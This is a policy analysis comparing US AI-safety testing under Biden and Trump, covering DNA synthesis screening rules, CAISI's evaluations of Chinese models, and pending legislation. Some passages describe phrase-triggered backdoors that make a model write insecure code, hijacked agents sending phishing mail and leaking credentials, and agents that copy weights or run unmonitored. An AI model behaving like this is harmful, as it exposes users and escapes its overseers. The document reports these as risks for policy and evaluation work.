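Trump's advance on DNA screening was smaller than a comparison of the memorandum and the Plan may suggest. In the memorandum, Biden asked agencies to support better screening algorithms but did not require anyone to use them. However, he had already addressed DNA orders in his 2023 executive order, which led to a screening framework in April 2024. Under that framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

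Under the framework, suppliers had to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI (*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*). Suppliers attested to their own compliance. The duties were due to begin on 26 April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*). Nine days later, in the May 2025 order, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

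The order also came more than two months before the Plan. It already tied screening to federal research money and called for enforcement, and Hopkins notes that the Plan's recommendation mirrors it. The advisers mainly added the proposal that suppliers share data on suspicious customers. Their support for enforcement still had some value, because they presented DNA screening as a defense against AI-enabled attacks, as Biden's officials had.

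Based on the order, Hopkins expected the revised framework on 1 August 2025. It did not appear, and accounts differ about what rules applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk says the Trump administration "nixed" Biden's framework, but ASPR's notice said only that agencies would revise or replace it. In October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that suppliers would soon have to look for sequences with a dangerous function, as well as those resembling known threats. The change was due on 13 October, but the government had not issued the promised guidance. The 2024 framework therefore seems to have formally survived, but suppliers preparing for the new standard had little help and good reason to expect different rules.

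On 5 November the White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe the main changes.

| Feature | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
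| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers attest to it themselves | NIST verifies the screeners; the federal health department lists approved suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to the authorities; suppliers report unresolved concerns |
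| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Under the new policy, suppliers must submit every order of at least 50 letters to a screener, a service that checks sequences and may be separate from the company that makes the DNA. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the technical standards, maintain the method for identifying sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This gives NIST a practical role in improving screening tools, a task that Biden's memorandum had divided among several agencies.

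Researchers and their institutions also face stronger penalties. They can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also becomes a condition of federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A university that falsely claimed to follow the rules could face legal action as well as lose a grant.

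In this respect, Trump's officials have carried out the Plan's recommendation more fully than many of its other recommendations on dangerous AI. But the requirements take effect in stages and will not fully apply until October 2027, nearly two and a half years after researchers were supposed to start buying from suppliers that followed the 2024 rules.

### Orders the policy doesn't cover

The policy is enforced through federal research funding, so a private company or individual who receives none can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require them to. Those that sell only to private customers have little financial reason to pay for screening.

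Several biosecurity researchers gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make misuse harder, but pointed out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. The split-order problem therefore seems to remain, despite the Plan's recommendation on sharing data.

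Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop synthesizers apply to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. She also noted that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

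NIST has less than a year to produce standards and verify screeners. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that it would receive enough money to do so much work so quickly. If NIST is late, suppliers may have no verified screener to use when the purchasing rules take effect. Officials would then have to delay the rules or accept weaker proof of compliance.

Only Congress can readily extend screening to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening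 Protects American Biotech* says it would cover every provider selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. A separate bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards.

DNA suppliers have unusually strong reasons to want regulation. Screening costs money and delays orders, so under the present arrangement, which Gammack calls "largely an honor system", a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. A universal rule would protect the public and keep companies that screen from losing business to those that don't.

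On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They warned that AI may remove some of the knowledge barriers to making biological weapons. The AI companies also had an interest in the requirement, because the costs of screening fall mainly on DNA suppliers and AI developers remain free to release their models. Screening would still provide some protection if a model's safeguards failed, or if a foreign developer published a dangerous model that the US government had not tested.

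American legislation alone would not cover foreign suppliers that sell elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. Trump's advisers recommended working with allies to get screening adopted internationally once American screening had matured. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could encourage foreign companies to adopt the same standards without a treaty. This would work best for suppliers with many American customers, and a federal law would give them more reason to comply than rules limited to research grants.

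The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine Cotton's bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

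## What left the list of dangers to test for, and what joined it

Both administrations listed cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons as dangers to test for. Biden also wanted the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could cause harm by acting on their own, and to consider risks to people's rights. Trump's advisers left both out of the Plan's passage on frontier models. They added explosives and several concerns about foreign AI, and CAISI later published a series of reports on Chinese models.

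The table shows the differences, using AGORA's copy of the memorandum and AGORA's copy of the Plan.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum | The Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Models that carry out malicious behavior autonomously | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | Absent from the passage on frontier models |
| Models that automate the making of other dangerous models | Same tests | Absent |
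| Privacy, discrimination, free expression, personal safety | Cover in unclassified tests, as appropriate | Absent from the passage on frontier models |
| Harassment and impersonation | Guidance for developers | Measures against deepfakes in court |
| Explosives | Not named | Evaluate, with the other weapons |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not among the institute's tests | Evaluate |
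| Spread of foreign AI and state of international competition | Not among the institute's tests | Assess |
| Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party positions | Not named | Research, and publish as appropriate |

### Models that act on their own

Biden asked for tests of whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", for example by working through a long cyberattack without a person directing each step. He also asked for tests of whether it could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous abilities. A model that gave poor advice about pathogens might still be able to train a specialized model that gave good advice, and a tester who only asked the original model about pathogens would miss that danger.

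An evaluator can measure a model's ability to do harm by giving it a harmful goal and some tools, and seeing how far it gets without help. To learn how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked for harm, the evaluator can give it a harmless task and watch whether it breaks rules to complete it. Biden wrote about capabilities, so he probably had tests of ability mainly in mind, but he also let the institute add other risks it identified.

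Trump's advisers did not explain why they left out autonomy. Lutnick had already omitted it when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and officials may have thought it too speculative in mid-2025. They did not prohibit testing for it. Lutnick and the Plan both introduced their lists of dangers with "such as", and Biden's instruction stood until June 2026. The Plan mentions malicious behavior only in adversaries' AI systems.

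Elsewhere, the Plan approaches the same problem through research. It acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, lead a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), AI control systems, and robustness against hostile inputs. The main reason is military, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense or wherever else lives are at stake.

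Biden had already told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and mentioned interpretability as one possible subject. The Plan is more definite, proposing a specific program and an agency to lead it.

But funding research on a problem is different from testing each new model for it. Researchers look for general methods, which may take years to develop and may not work, while testers answer a narrower question about one model. If DARPA's researchers found a way in 2028 to detect hidden plans inside a model, it would be too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model in 2026. Testers do need the research, because unless someone understands why a model behaves well, a good result only covers the situations they tried. The Plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws, but an occasional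 event would not routinely cover new models.

### Does CAISI test autonomy anyway?

CAISI's public work includes some testing of autonomy as part of measuring cyber risk. The clearest example is in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

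The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Many real networks would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers had built in. The test comes close to measuring the autonomous malicious behavior that Biden asked about, but it does not show whether the model would attack anything without instructions.

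CAISI does not appear to have published a test of whether a model can develop and deploy other dangerous models. It does measure programming skill, for example by having models rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. A model would need this skill to build another model, but CAISI reports the scores as measures of software engineering.

In October 2026 the office, by then called CAISSI, addressed autonomy in ten practices on AI incidents for developers, which it issued with the NSA and CISA. The agencies count an agent's actions as an "SI control incident" only if they were uninstructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). They treat actions as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent or planted a backdoor in it. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They are particularly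 concerned that agents could copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run models where nobody is monitoring them.

The practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. Its staff have therefore probably seen some uncontrolled behavior, but the guidance leaves monitoring to the developers, and it is not publicly known whether CAISSI checks each new American model for such behavior. By November the public was increasingly anxious about out-of-control agents, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials could no longer easily justify leaving autonomy off the list by saying that nobody had demonstrated the risk.

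### Rights, harassment and impersonation

Biden's instructions on rights were weaker than those on autonomy. He wanted the institute's unclassified tests to address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups, but only as appropriate and with no deadline. He didn't include any of these among the dangers he listed for the first two models to be tested. The institute's guidance for developers did have to cover societal risks, such as harassment and impersonation.

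Trump's AI Action Plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Biden had been concerned about discrimination by AI systems. The plan instead proposes a condition in federal contracts to prevent "top-down ideological bias" in the language models that the government buys. The condition would not apply to developers that don't sell to the government.

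The Plan treats fake audio, photos and videos mainly as a problem for courts. It recommends that the government consider a voluntary benchmark for forensic work on deepfakes and a standard for agencies that hear cases. It also mentions a law Trump signed against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. These measures deal with a fake after someone has made it, while Biden's guidance would have told developers how to reduce such misuse when they built and released their models.

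### Explosives and backdoors

The AI Action Plan added explosives, the E in CBRNE, without giving a reason. Far more people could make a conventional bomb than a nuclear or biological weapon, so an AI model's help with bombs might lead to more attacks, even if each one killed fewer people. But CAISI's current mandate on NIST's website doesn't include explosives among its examples of risks, which are the same ones Lutnick gave. None of the main findings that CAISI announced about Chinese models concerned explosives either.

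Backdoors are a harder addition to test for. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code. An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this, because the tester doesn't know the phrase. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of a trillion sequences (10,000<sup>3</sup>). CAISI's published work deals mostly with security weaknesses that are easier to find.

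### What CAISI found in Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, two months after the Plan, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The main findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* were these:

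- **Ability:** The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.
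- **Jailbreaking:** With a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
- **Party positions:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.
- **Adoption:** Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

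In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. A business would have good reason to avoid such an agent. But a careless developer could produce these weaknesses as easily as a hostile government could, and NIST did not announce finding a backdoor.

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber and software tasks. It scored 40.0 percent on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5, though it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

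CAISI's 2026 reports concentrate on how far Chinese models are behind American ones. In CAISI (2026), evaluators used a method from educational testing, with models in place of students, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>), which is one half when the two are equal.

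On CAISI's usual scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of success, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 Pro that far behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months.

| Chinese model | CAISI's report | American model of similar ability | Approximate lag |
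|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, cyber only | July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The lags for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates in CAISI's report. They matter to the Plan's argument that American models preview what adversaries will soon have. If CAISI's comparison is right, the government had only about four months after the release of Opus 4.6 before anyone could download a Chinese model with similar hacking ability. Testing Opus 4.6 before release would have added some time, but not necessarily much.

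The overall lag may have shortened less than the table suggests, because CAISI changed its tasks. V4 Pro scored 46 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. The benchmarks described in the GLM-5.2 report don't include that test, which may be part of why GLM-5.2 looked stronger.

None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks. But unlike the leading American models, it never managed to run its own code on a target in the 41 exploit tasks.

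### Objections to the method

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in a personal blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, and said there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly.

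Hartford's point is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats the report as proof of Chinese sabotage. It doesn't weaken the hijacking and jailbreaking results, which matter whether or not the developer intended the flaws. For example, a company has a serious problem if its AI agent gives the company's passwords to a stranger.

Some details of the V4 Pro report also make deliberate bias less likely. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported a result unfavorable to American companies: V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders still have to trust CAISI on the benchmarks it keeps private.

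A more serious difficulty is that CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared models in different setups. CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers, but tested American models such as Opus 4.8 with the extra protections that their developers run alongside them. This reflects what customers get, but part of the gap may be between downloadable and hosted models rather than between Chinese and American ones. CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own service, so the results don't show what happens to its users' data.

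CAISI described its Kimi K2 score as a measure of censorship, but the score is the average share of party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. A model that refused to discuss a forbidden subject would be censored without repeating any party position. CAISI also expanded its set of questions after the DeepSeek report, so readers can't directly compare the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 scores. The V4 Pro announcement and the GLM-5.2 report have no section on party positions, which Representative Khanna complained about in August 2026.

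### Risk testing or competitive intelligence?

CAISI's reports on Chinese models cover both danger and competition. Tests of hacking ability, safeguards and hijacking help the government and businesses judge danger, while prices, downloads and mathematics scores mostly show how American companies compare with their competitors. Senator Budd praised the DeepSeek research for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms and for showing how Chinese and American models compare in ability (Budd).

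Trump's advisers wanted CAISI to conduct national security evaluations and analyze global competition. They included it among the agencies that would collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. According to NIST, CAISI counts seventeen tasks that it received under the Plan, and it lists both kinds of work.

Biden had also told the AI Safety Institute to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' general abilities in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning, but he assigned the study of American companies' competitive advantages to his economic advisers. Under Trump, the office that tests American models for danger also has to report on how far ahead they are.

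Combining these jobs is practical because the same hacking test can show whether a Chinese model is dangerous and how it compares with an American one. But a Commerce Secretary who wants evidence of American dominance has more reason to publicize weaknesses in foreign models than in American ones.

The reports also include results for American models, which CAISI tested for comparison. For its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it tested several American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. The American results, which appear in the report's appendix, are among the few measurements of an American model's dangerous abilities that the US government has published.

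## Legal force, deadlines, reports and the rescission of 2026

Biden ordered federal agencies to test AI models for these dangers, while Trump's advisers only recommended it. Biden also set deadlines and told agencies to report their findings to the president. But nearly all the deadlines fell after he left office, and Trump could cancel the orders and did so on 5 June 2026. Most of what remains depends on voluntary agreements, newer presidential directives and the general powers of a few agencies.

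### How binding the orders were

Biden's memorandum gave agencies more than 80 compulsory assignments, by the count in Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*. The official text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), uses the word "shall" for nearly all of them, but the duties vary in strength:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) "shall develop" the ability to run classified cyber tests.
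- The Department of Energy "shall seek to develop" a similar ability for nuclear and radiological dangers.
- The AI Safety Institute "shall pursue" tests of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation".
- Eight agencies "shall, as appropriate", give priority to research on AI safety.

Only the first of these required a result. The Department of Energy only had to make an effort, the institute also needed a willing company, and the eight agencies could largely decide for themselves what was appropriate.

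An official who ignored any of these instructions would have been disobeying the president, but an outsider could probably have done little about it. Presidents usually state in their directives that these create no rights anyone can enforce in court, and Trump did so in both his January 2025 order on AI and NSPM-11. In practice, a deadline therefore mainly lets a superior ask on that date whether the work is finished, and by the time most of these deadlines arrived, the superiors worked for Trump.

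Shaw also pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of the memorandum before formally repealing anything. The fact that the memorandum remained formally in force is therefore weak evidence that agencies were still following it.

The AI Action Plan's passage on frontier models sets no dates or reporting duties. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the passage on the day of publication but wrote that the Plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

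### The dates

| Deadline | Days after signing | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | 30 | A working group on buying AI for defense and intelligence |
| 8 December 2024 | 45 | A coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers |
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Testing capabilities at the NSA and the Department of Energy |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | The institute's first tests, its guidance for developers, and the first nuclear evaluations |
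| 21 July 2025 | 270 | The first yearly reports, and the pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 24 October 2025 | 365 | A joint report on making agencies' AI systems work together |

Only the first two deadlines fell during Biden's presidency, and both were for setting up committees. The 90-day tasks, on visas, recruitment and intelligence priorities, were due two days after Trump's inauguration. Biden's officials could start the testing work early, as the institute did, but could not ensure that anyone finished it.

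### The reports to the president

Biden required several overlapping reports, from which the president would have learned what the tests had found and whether agencies were running them.

The AI Safety Institute had to report at least once a year on the safety assessments it had conducted or received from other agencies, which had 30 days to send theirs. The institute had to say whether any model had needed fixes, whether the fixes had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough. The Department of Energy had to write a similar yearly assessment for nuclear and radiological risks, covering every evaluation from the previous 12 months.

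A third set of reports covered the memorandum as a whole. The Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and two other bodies each had to give the president a "detailed accounting" of what they had done about every task, including those in the classified annex, and a plan for further action. An agency that had run no tests would have had to explain this in its report. The reports from Defense and the intelligence director had to include the NSA's account in full. All these reports were due every year for at least five years after the first.

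All the first reports were due by 21 July 2025, two days before the White House published the Plan. They were to reach the president through his national security adviser, a post that Marco Rubio held when he signed the Plan's introduction. The Plan's passage on frontier models doesn't mention the reports, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't exist, because they may have been secret and the Plan was probably almost finished when they were due. Biden didn't require agencies to publish them, and Trump later rescinded the memorandum without mentioning them.

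A second round would normally have been due by 21 July 2026, but Trump rescinded the memorandum about six weeks earlier. Only the first due date had passed in a series planned to run until at least 2030.

### Why the memorandum outlasted two reviews

In his first week, Trump opened two reviews that could have ended the memorandum much sooner. One covered all of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due by early March 2025. The other covered everything done under Biden's 2023 executive order and was required by section 5 of Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

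The second review could cover the memorandum, but agency heads could only suspend, revise or rescind agency actions, or grant exemptions in the meantime. They could not repeal a president's instruction. For example, the Commerce Secretary could have withdrawn guidance that the AI Safety Institute had written, but Biden's instruction to write it would have stood until Trump cancelled it. Trump did not name the memorandum in the order, set a deadline for the review, or require anyone to publish the results.

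In January 2025 Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to be dropped first. He thought much of the testing might survive because, unlike the reporting requirement in the 2023 order, it imposed no duties on private companies. He also considered it possible that Trump would repeal the whole memorandum because that was easier than revising it piece by piece. Trump did repeal all of it, more than sixteen months later.

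The delay doesn't show that Trump's officials approved of the testing provisions, since they may have had more urgent things to do. The reasons they eventually gave had little to do with testing for dangerous abilities. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet issued with the new memorandum, calls Biden's version outdated and criticizes "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers.

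### What replaced it

Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. One sentence of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026; unofficial copy online) "rescinds and replaces" the old memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump didn't list this guidance, but it presumably includes the framework Biden's officials wrote on how national security agencies may use AI. It is less clear whether it includes the institute's guidance for private developers, which also built on work under the 2023 order.

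Biden addressed his memorandum to the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services and the director of the National Science Foundation, among others, and gave their organizations tasks related to dangerous AI abilities. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to none of the three. NSPM-11 thus ended the Commerce Department's presidential instruction to lead unclassified testing, even though it was not addressed to the department. The department's testing office kept working under Lutnick's 2025 directive.

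Trump did order several kinds of work related to testing:

- **Test methods.** By 3 October 2026 the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review them before any publication.
- **A test range.** By 3 September officials had to write a plan for giving agencies enough computing power. The plan should include a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.
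- **Protection from theft.** By 3 October the NSA and other agencies had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology.

The first two are mainly meant to ensure that the government's own systems work. Trump wanted these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined each word. A reliable system, for instance, performs as required without failing. A model could meet all four standards and still teach someone to make a nerve agent. A test range could help find that out, but Trump did not ask for it to be used on companies' unreleased models.

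The third task is to protect models from spies and imitators. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes one of the main worries, distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains another model to imitate its answers. In April 2026 the White House had accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale". Protecting models reduces one of the risks that Biden's tests were meant to measure, because a thief who copies a model also gets its dangerous abilities. But without tests, the government can't easily tell which models most need protecting.

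The published text does not require any agency to test whether commercial models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Trump's classified annex, due by 3 September, could contain such a requirement, but Biden had put his main testing tasks in the public part of his memorandum, where companies and members of Congress could read them.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, two former officials give separate and somewhat different assessments of the change. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says that Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary testing, while Trump brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees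 "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect those agencies.

Horowitz's judgment is reasonable for the government's own use of AI, since both presidents wanted commanders to remain responsible for it. It doesn't apply to tests of private companies' models for dangerous abilities, which Trump left out. Nguyen's contrast combines these tests with agencies' checks of whether a model is fit for their own use. Biden had also left those checks to agencies, and CAISI's voluntary tests continued under Trump. The larger change is that the new memorandum covers only the agencies' checks.

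Contracts give NSPM-11 a force that Biden's testing provisions lacked. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises companies that NSPM-11's policies will probably become requirements for government contractors. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it could also delay a developer that needs to fix a dangerous flaw in every copy of its model.

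### What authority is left

The Department of Energy has the strongest legal basis for testing because its responsibility for nuclear weapons comes from statute. The NSA's leading role in cyber tests comes from Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which he or a later president can revoke.

The Commerce Department's office is in a weaker position. It can't issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes, though its findings might lead other agencies to do so. Congress has not written the office's duties into law, so a new Commerce Secretary could rewrite them, as Lutnick did. Biological and chemical testing of frontier models depends more on this office than nuclear or cyber testing does, so a change of policy at Commerce could harm it the most.

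Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, would fix this. It would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize its funding through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" but withdrew amendments to raise it and to lift the limit on how many technical experts the office could hire, because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

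The annual defense authorization act is another possible route. Nguyen wants Congress to use defense and intelligence bills to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and fund independent evaluation. That would protect testing of the government's own systems, but lawmakers would have to add the rest of Biden's program to restore it. The defense bill for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished on 1 December, and much of the pressure to add AI provisions concerned chip exports to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

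Other proposals would go well beyond Biden's voluntary system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic has shown a draft bill to members of Congress.

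| Proposal | Who would assess models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The NSA, before release and after major changes | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Developers and independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
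| Anthropic's draft | Developers, and independent evaluators registered with Commerce | Commerce could ask a federal judge to suspend the model |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making Biden's tests compulsory. Its reviews would examine whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill would also give the NSA the main role in testing for biological and chemical risks, for which Biden had relied on the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute.

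Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

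Some Democrats want civilian agencies to have a larger part. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, and Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework in October that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). They will have more influence from January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses of Congress. But the party will have only 56 of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and it will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan support is also uncertain. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the bill, has been rewriting it and may go ahead without him.

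For now, as CNA observed in October, American AI policy relies mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges by companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is one of these pledges, and it covers only the companies that signed it. Its monitoring and outside audits may produce useful tests, but they don't restore the duties federal agencies lost in June.

### One model on three dates

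If an American company has trained a model that is very good at both biology and hacking, and plans to release it in six weeks, what happens next depends on the date.

| | November 2024 | August 2025 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company contacts | The AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI, and the agencies running the June 2026 cyber program |
| Who tests for hacking | The institute | CAISI, and the NSA if its classified tests are ready | CAISSI, and the NSA with other agencies |
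| Who tests for biological danger | The institute | CAISI, and the Department of Energy if its pilot project is ready | CAISSI |
| Whom the testers must tell | The developer, the national security adviser and other agencies as appropriate | On paper, the same people | Nobody, under the published directives |

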